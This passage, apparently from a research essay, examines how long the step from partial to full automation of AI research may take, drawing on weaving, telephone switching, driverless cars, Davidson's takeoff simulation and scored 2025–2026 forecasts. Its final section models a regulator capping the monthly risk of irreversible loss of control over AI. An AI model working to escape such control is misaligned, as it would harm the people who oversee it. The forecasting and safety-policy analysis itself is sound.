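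The group's later analysis, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), separates several kinds of skill and finds that AI reaches human levels at different times on different skills. AI has already passed every group of people on scientific knowledge. On long, multi-step tasks, it was only reaching the level of skilled non-specialists in August 2026. On abstract puzzles, the trend reaches the level of domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028, but four of the ten runs put today's best models below the average person. The dates are rough because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test have data.

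Tests also leave out some of the abilities that make people hard to replace. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has passed experts on many well-specified tasks, but people remain far better at staying reliable over long projects and solving new kinds of problems.

### Weaving

Output per hour in cotton weaving rose about fifty-fold between 1800 and 1900, so a yard of cloth came to need only 2% as much labour. If growth was steady, at about 4% a year, weavers would have saved 20% of the labour within six years. Getting from 20% to 90% would have taken another 53 years, and getting from 90% to 98% another 41, even though growth never slowed.

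James Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, found that much of the nineteenth-century growth in weavers' hourly output came from better workers, who spent less time monitoring their looms. Part of the century therefore went into people learning to work with the machines. Weaving still needed weavers in 1900, so it was not fully automated even after a hundred years.

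### Telephone operators

Telephone switching has clearer dates. Almon Strowger invented a switch in 1889 that connected calls without an operator, and AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), dial service had reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. At congressional hearings around that time, people worried that complete mechanisation was only a few years away. The last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, changed over to dial in 1978. AT&T took 21 years to reach 60% and another 38 to finish.

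Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the 30 years before 1919 mostly to how many other activities depended on operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. To replace them, AT&T needed new telephones, wiring, directories and billing methods, and had to teach customers to dial. It also needed a way to dial exchanges that had names instead of numbers, which is why telephone dials have letters.

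Their model shows why a firm in this position may skip partial automation. Suppose that serving a customer costs 85 cents when people do everything, 90 cents when machines connect the calls but billing and other work stay manual, and 65 cents when machines do everything. Partial automation costs the most because the two methods work poorly together. The firm will stay fully manual until it can afford to change everything at once, which delays the early milestone and shortens the interval, as in Davidson's toy model of partial automation.

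AT&T as a whole still took decades because it had thousands of exchanges of very different sizes. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, passing a billion at about 45,000 subscribers, so machines saved far more in large cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange was automated.

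These dates show when AT&T used the switches, which worked earlier. But Davidson counts a task as automatable only if firms would profit from automating it, and AT&T would not have profited in small towns. Some of the 59 years after 1919 would therefore belong in his interval. Even complete dial service did not remove all operators, because people still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. AT&T's engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators, but in smaller cities the number fell by only nearly half.

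### Driverless cars

Driving is still only partly automated. In 1995, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98% of the distance while they worked the pedals. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix.

Waymo's service has grown quickly since. By September 2026, it ran commercial driverless taxis in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California, it provided 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, and nearly half of the miles it drives there carry no passenger (Hubbard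 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If Californians make 80 million car trips a day, Waymo provides less than 0.1% of them.

Progress in driving is also slower than in coding. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the time horizon of Tesla's driving software doubles about 0.6 times a year. At that pace, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take about 17 years. At the pace recently measured in coding, one doubling every four months, they would take a little over three.

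### Which causes of delay apply to AI research

Of the causes of delay, the difficulty of the remaining tasks most clearly applies to AI research. A driverless car must cope with every rare event, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, so a person had to stay in the seat for the whole journey even when the car did 98% of the steering. In AI research, the equivalent may be choosing which experiments are worth running. However, a laboratory can tolerate more mistakes than a taxi service, since a badly chosen experiment usually wastes only computing time. AI could therefore take over this task while still less reliable than a driverless car has to be.

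Reorganising work should take less time in AI research than it did at AT&T. AT&T had to retrain millions of customers and convert exchanges one by one, whereas an AI laboratory has a few thousand employees who write their own tools. Once an AI system can do a task, the laboratory can run thousands of copies. But research tasks depend on each other. Human review already limits Anthropic's gains from AI-written code, much as manual billing would have limited AT&T's gains from machine switching.

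Of the causes of delay, regulation applies least to AI research at present. Waymo needs permits to carry passengers in California, but few rules stop a laboratory from letting AI run its experiments, though governments could change that. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulation caused the delay even at AT&T, because the rules rewarded spending on equipment. State-owned telephone services, which operated under different rules, took 64 years to replace manual exchanges in Britain and 79 in Australia. Workers can also resist automation without any law. *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery Continued*, an old comparison of English and American mills, reports that English unions opposed automatic looms because they feared that weavers would get more work without a matching rise in pay.

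The same comparison illustrates the effect of capital already in place. English mills spun a soft yarn that suited their cloth but not automatic looms, so a mill that wanted those looms would also have had to change its yarn. AI research has little of this problem, because a laboratory can usually run a new model on the chips that ran the old one. Laboratories are instead short of chips for experiments, which they can relieve by buying more.

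All four causes apply in the wider economy. A hospital that wants AI to handle its records has to deal with old software, established routines, privacy rules and some cases that AI gets wrong.

### Whether AI's final stretch would be as long

On one reading of this history, the last tasks take the longest to automate, so a forecaster should expect AI to move quickly through the middle of the range and then slow down. The AT&T and driving cases support this, and the arithmetic of weaving shows that such a slowdown can happen even at a steady rate of improvement. But these cases may not be typical, because historians are drawn to long delays. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly because farmers and doctors had to change little else to use them. They also list slow cases, such as the American tax authority's switch to computers in the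 1960s, which required a new system for identifying taxpayers and a reorganisation of its offices.

AI may go from partial to full automation faster than these earlier technologies did, because AI that does AI research would help build its successors. Power looms did not speed up the design of later looms, and chess programs did not write better chess programs.

If looms had helped to improve looms, and progress had sped up by a factor of 1/(1 − x) as the automated share x rose, which is Davidson's smallest gain, weaving would have gone from 20% to 98% automated in about 20 years instead of 94. The help would have been greatest near the end, when little work was left for people. Even with the highest exponent Kwa considers, 0.35, his formula gives 49 years for the same step. Neither figure allows for diminishing returns to research.

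Faster research shortens only the part of an interval spent improving the technology. Suppose a final stretch lasts 40 years, of which 15 go into improving the technology and 25 into installing it. If AI makes the research 2.5 times as fast, as in Davidson's simulation, the total falls only to 31 years. If 35 of the 40 years go into improving the technology, the total falls to 19. The correction should therefore be large for AI research, where laboratories have little to install, and smaller for work like AT&T's, where the company still had to install better switches in every small town.

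## How much the dates depend on the interval

Changing the estimated interval between partial and full automation changes the forecast date of full automation, but whether that date moves earlier or later depends on what else the forecaster holds fixed. Two forecasters who both lengthen their estimate of the interval can therefore move their dates in opposite directions without either making a mistake.

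### Two anchors

Davidson holds the compute needed for full automation fixed, with a best guess of 10³⁶ operations, so the gap only determines how much less compute is needed for 20% automation. A wider gap lowers that requirement, so AI meets it sooner, and investment and AI's help with research also start sooner. Full automation then comes earlier, even though the interval is longer.

Suppose full automation requires ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's AI. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until AI reaches the 20% level, and by two a year after that because AI does part of the research. If the gap between the 20% level and full automation is four orders of magnitude, AI reaches the 20% level in six years and full automation two years later, for a total of eight years. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, the two stages take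 four years and three years, for a total of seven.

Other forecasters hold today's observed level of automation fixed. Suppose they judge that today's AI is two orders of magnitude of compute short of the 20% level. AI then reaches that level in two years, whatever the gap between 20% and full automation. Crossing that gap takes another two years if it is four orders of magnitude, or three years if it is six. The wider gap delays full automation by a year because it raises the compute that full automation needs.

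| Held fixed | Gap | Years to 20% | Interval | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for full automation | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Compute for full automation | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Today's level of automation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Today's level of automation | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Davidson's result depends entirely on AI speeding up research. Without that speedup, ten orders of magnitude would take ten years wherever the 20% level lay. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* makes the more general point that counting the work of AI that falls short of full automation makes the forecast date earlier.

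The choice of anchor usually follows from the evidence a forecaster trusts. Davidson's simulation and *GATE* rely on comparisons with the brain, so their users naturally hold the end point fixed. The AI Futures Project originally relied on measured time horizons, which tie its forecast to what AI can do now. Someone who trusts both kinds of evidence can't choose the gap freely, because the distances to 20% and to full automation already determine it.

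People argued about this before Davidson's report. Paul Christiano wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. Yudkowsky (2021), of MIRI, called this framing disingenuous. Those who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from the present. The effects come "sooner" only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and estimates of that date depend on one's view of how AI improves.

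Davidson's result also holds only if nothing else changes with the gap. One critic kept the requirement at 10³⁶ operations but widened the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, made the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck on research, and stopped AI from making up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson's simulation then gave a later date for full automation. The three changes could well occur together, since AI that is hard to fit into ordinary work might cause all of them. But the example may exaggerate the delay, much of which could come from the limit on thinking for longer. Davidson estimates that thinking for longer brings the date forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario.

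An early date for full automation can also limit the length of the interval. If world output first doubles within a single year in 2029, the transition is slow in Christiano's sense only if output also doubled over 2025–2028, which requires growth of about 19% a year. Growth so far has been around 3% a year, so anyone who expects the first one-year doubling in 2029 has to expect a fast transition.

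### A rerun from the observed level

Early in 2025 another forecaster reran Davidson's simulation with two changes, the first of which was faster growth in the inputs. The original simulation had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Newer data from Epoch AI implied about 12-fold, because the amount of computation grew four- to five-fold a year and algorithms became about three times as efficient. The forecaster called this five times as fast, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. In orders of magnitude, the rate rose from 0.4 to 1.1 a year, so a given gap takes a little over a third as long to cross.

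The second change replaced the anchor with the forecaster's estimate that systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. The estimate was based partly on RE-Bench, where the best AI systems did about as well as human researchers working for four hours. The forecaster also checked it against what researchers might pay for AI tools, which he or she put at about $500 a month. For a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, 1% of their work is worth about $400 a month.

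The forecaster then worked upwards from those systems. Davidson estimates that going from 1% to 20% automation takes about two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four, for a total of six. The move from 1% to 2.5% is 1.3 of the 4.3 doublings between 1% and 20%, so it uses about 0.6 of the first two orders of magnitude and leaves about 5.4 to reach full automation. The forecaster estimated that the 2024 systems had used roughly 10²⁷ operations of effective compute and that full automation would take 2 × 10³², which is 5.3 orders of magnitude more. This is one five-thousandth of Davidson's 10³⁶.

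| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| New anchor only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone saves about five years and the new anchor alone saves eight, but together they save only eleven, because faster growth saves less time when the distance is shorter.

The interval changed much less than the date. Going from 20% to 100% took about four years in the original settings and two to three after the changes, so most of the eleven-year reduction came from the period before the 20% level. When the forecaster raised growth in world chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, the interval shortened by only about four months.

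The forecaster added three scenarios by hand, outside the simulation:

| Scenario | AI research automated by 2024 systems | Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Growth of inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | No slowdown | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Modest slowdown | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Serious slowdown | About 2035 |

The aggressive scenario has the narrowest gap and the earliest date. The forecaster noted that narrowing the gap in Davidson's interactive model would have made the date later. In these scenarios, a narrower gap lowers the compute that full automation needs, because the forecaster starts from what AI could already do.

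The forecaster measured the automation of AI research but applied a gap that Davidson had estimated for the whole economy, which is a weakness because AI research is probably easier to automate. If AI can do twice as large a share of research as of other work, automating 2.5% of research corresponds to automating 1.25% of the economy. That is one doubling lower, which adds about 0.5 orders of magnitude to the gap, or five months at the faster growth rate. The forecaster expected this difference to partly offset another omission, the early help that AI gives to research.

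### The sum by hand

The rerun depends mainly on a division that anyone can repeat:

5.3 orders of magnitude ÷ 1.08 a year = 4.9 years

Counting from the end of 2024, this gives late 2029. The simulation's date is about a year earlier because AI speeds up research along the way. The next table changes one number at a time and leaves out this speedup. The rows that change the gap keep the 20% level at 1.3 orders of magnitude above the 2024 systems.

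| Change | Orders of magnitude left | Growth a year | Years | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.08 | 4.9 | Late 2029 |
| Gap of 2 instead of 4 | 3.3 | 1.08 | 3.1 | Early 2028 |
| Gap of 8 instead of 4 | 9.3 | 1.08 | 8.6 | Mid-2033 |
| 2024 systems automate 1% | 6.0 | 1.08 | 5.6 | Mid-2030 |
| 2024 systems automate 10% | 4.4 | 1.08 | 4.1 | Early 2029 |
| Full automation needs 10³⁶ operations | 9.0 | 1.08 | 8.3 | Spring 2033 |
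| Effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year | 5.3 | 0.75 | 7.1 | Early 2032 |
| Effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 5.3 | 0.40 | 13.3 | Spring 2038 |

The date depends least on the estimate of current automation, even though that sounds like the shakiest input. Raising the estimate from 1% to 10% moves the date by only a year and a half, because the low percentages are close together in compute. A gap at the top of Davidson's plausible range moves it by almost four years, and a return to his old growth rate moves it by more than eight.

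The forecaster expected progress to slow to 5.6-fold a year by the early 2030s, when the largest data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If growth starts at 12-fold a year and slows gradually, the date falls between those in the first row and the 5.6-fold row.

The sums and the simulation disagree most when growth is slow. With the new anchor and the old growth rate, the simulation gave 2032, six years earlier than the sum. In those settings, AI helps with research, and investment also jumps once AI can do 6% of tasks. With the faster growth rate, the forecaster assumed that investment was already growing at the higher pace, so no later jump could save time. For a requirement of 10³⁶ operations, the simulation gave a later date than the sum, late 2034 instead of spring 2033, probably because the simulation limits any one training run to a tenth of the world's AI chips and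 the sum doesn't.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In the rerun's central scenario, AI could automate at least 10% of AI research by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028.

Nobody measured the 2025 figure well enough to score it. Kwa assumed 25% to 50% for January 2026, but according to Anthropic's index, Claude led under 1% of the work in February. The 2026 figure looks right or slightly late, since Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research by August. The hand calculation is about as accurate. Going from 2.5% to 20% takes 1.3 orders of magnitude, which gives spring 2026 at 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. These comparisons all rely on one company's rating of supervised work, which falls short of automation in Davidson's sense.

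The forecast of 50% by the end of 2027 already looks slow compared with the same index. Even a straight line through Anthropic's two figures reaches 51% in February 2027, ten months earlier.

For 2025 the forecaster expected AI companies' revenue to rise three- to tenfold. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*), near the bottom of that range. Anthropic's revenue has grown almost 13-fold a year on average since late 2024.

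The forecaster expected most of society to wake up to AI in 2026, with a surge of investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). That is a surge, but the forecaster understood Davidson's "wake-up" to mean trillions of dollars of investment across the whole supply chain. The forecaster also expected mass layoffs in some industries, directly attributed to AI, but doubted their size. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a milder change than mass layoffs in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, estimating that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

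Some of the signs the forecaster attached to the aggressive scenario arrived late. One was that, by about the end of 2025, AI would saturate nearly all benchmarks from 2024 or earlier, including the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the harder fourth tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Another sign was papers in which AI had done most of the research, and in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. In the same scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, but in August Claude did none of Anthropic's research without supervision.

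The forecaster assumed that growth would slow from 2025, but it has not. METR's figure for early 2026 is 13-fold growth a year, slightly above the starting rate of 12-fold. AI's performance also improved faster, with METR's time horizon doubling roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If growth continues at this pace, the central scenario is too slow, unless the last tasks are much harder than a gap of four orders of magnitude implies.

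The rerun's date of late 2028 is no longer unusual. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he reluctantly holds the view that there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His milestone covers only AI research, whereas the rerun's date covers the whole economy, so he expects slightly slower progress than the matching years suggest.

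### Inputs that move the interval and inputs that move the date

Davidson tested his own simulation by moving each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while leaving the others alone. He ranked the inputs by their effect on the interval:

1. the compute needed for full automation
2. the effective compute gap
3. how much researchers duplicate each other's work
4. how much software improves with each doubling of research
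5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how far thinking for longer can make up for a smaller training run

The compute needed for full automation affects the dates most, more than the gap itself, because it both limits the gap and affects how much larger a share of the world's chips developers can buy during the interval.

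Ranking the factors by their effect on the date would give a different order. Thinking for longer has the smallest effect on the interval, but it brings full automation forward by about five years. That probably explains why the interactive model's default date is 2040, while Davidson's written summary gives 2044 as his best guess. He also estimates that a less cautious view of software progress would bring the date forward by two to five years.

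In Davidson's random simulations, lowering the median compute requirement to about 10³¹ operations moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034. A shorter interval between partial and full automation accounts for just over one of those nine years.

In Davidson's 2023 simulations, most of the uncertainty about the date of full automation comes from when AI reaches the 20% level. A tenth of the simulations reach full automation by 2030 and 80% by 2070, a span of about 40 years, while the interval varies by only about seven years between the same percentiles. Even knowing the interval exactly would therefore leave the date very uncertain. Once AI has reached the 20% level, only the interval remains uncertain. Kwa's note, which starts from today's automation, fits this pattern because the slope of his automation curve was one of only two inputs that moved his date much.

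Davidson also compares his best-guess dates with those of the Bio Anchors report:

| Operations for full automation | Gap | Bio Anchors | Davidson | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 |

The last row of Davidson's table gives a difference of 8 years, but the two dates beside it are 12 years apart, so one of the three numbers must be wrong. If the dates are right, raising the requirement a millionfold delays full automation by 19 years in Bio Anchors but by only 12 in Davidson's simulation. The simulation's delay is shorter because AI that falls short of full automation does some of the extra work, and it does more when the gap is wider.

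Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to that help and about two to faster growth in spending on training, while other features of his simulation make the date later. The comparison understates the shift, because Bio Anchors forecasts the arrival of AI that transforms the economy, which requires less than full automation.

He therefore thinks that avoiding full automation by 2060 would probably take both a very large compute requirement and a narrow gap. If the requirement were large but the gap wide, the world would still get AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy or speeds up research, and that AI would help bring about full automation.

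#### Kokotajlo's settings

Daniel Kokotajlo entered his own numbers when the simulation came out in 2023. He lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 3 × 10²⁹, the median he had assumed in his 2021 story about the coming years. He doubled the returns to software research because he thought this matched the evidence better. He also cut the gap from four orders of magnitude to two, reasoning that a smaller requirement probably comes with a smaller gap.

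With these settings, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and full automation followed in mid-2028. The 2024 figure is close to the 2.5% in the later rerun, and the 2026 figure is not far from Anthropic's 26% in August.

The date moved earlier because he cut the compute requirement by more than six orders of magnitude. With that requirement fixed, narrowing the gap from four to two would have delayed full automation, because AI would have started to help later.

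Kokotajlo and the later rerun both give 2028, but the rerun requires almost 700 times as much effective compute and offsets this with much faster growth. If growth in computing power stalled now, full automation would be much closer under Kokotajlo's settings than under the rerun's. The shared date is therefore weak evidence that either set of inputs is right.

### Plans that depend on the interval

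Advice and models that use someone else's interval are also subject to its uncertainty. For instance, the forecaster behind the rerun expected a period of one to five years in which AI would be the most important thing in the world and governments could still act. The forecaster advised preparing draft laws and plans for government AI projects, and avoiding desperate measures that would look premature if the period turned out long.

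In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes the interval in a calculation about proposals to slow the development of the most capable AI. A regulator might promise to keep the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI below a ceiling. The regulator might also promise that no milestone arrives more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. Gan asks how productive safety research has to be for the regulator to keep both promises.

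The period Gan models runs from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It starts long after Davidson's 20% level and ends near the point he calls full automation. Gan takes the period's length, 1.5 years at full speed, from the AI Futures Project.

With the allowed year of delay, development can last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final model without any added protection would be about 57 times as dangerous each month as the ceiling allows. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times to bring it down that far. If a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fits to the group's judgements. That makes 17.2 months before rounding. Safety research could be less productive than this and still finish in time, down to a limit:

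lowest workable productivity = 17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57 of the fitted value

Even that is a minimum, because the laboratory also needs computing power to develop the final model.

Gan proposes keeping both promises by doing the safety research first. If computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that spends a year on safety has four times as much computing power by the end. It can then follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use more of the rest for safety. The productivity this requires of safety research is at most 21% above the minimum that any policy needs. At that level of productivity, one version of the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

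The minimum depends directly on the 1.5-year interval. The table varies that interval and keeps Gan's other numbers.

| Step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Time available with a year's delay | Lowest workable productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 0.96 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 0.72 |
| 18 months | 30 months | 0.57 |
| 36 months | 48 months | 0.36 |

The dates probably depend on the interval more strongly than this. Part of the danger in Gan's model comes from advances in capability, so a laboratory that makes the same advances in six months takes on more danger each month. It would need more than 5.8 halvings to stay under the ceiling, and a slower laboratory would need fewer.

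Gan takes the 1.5 years as given and treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown, but the forecasters who supplied the 1.5-year figure are unsure of it. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which lies beyond Top-Expert-Dominating AI, in less than a year. If that happened, the productivity of safety research would have to be at least 72% of Gan's fitted value for a regulator to keep both promises.
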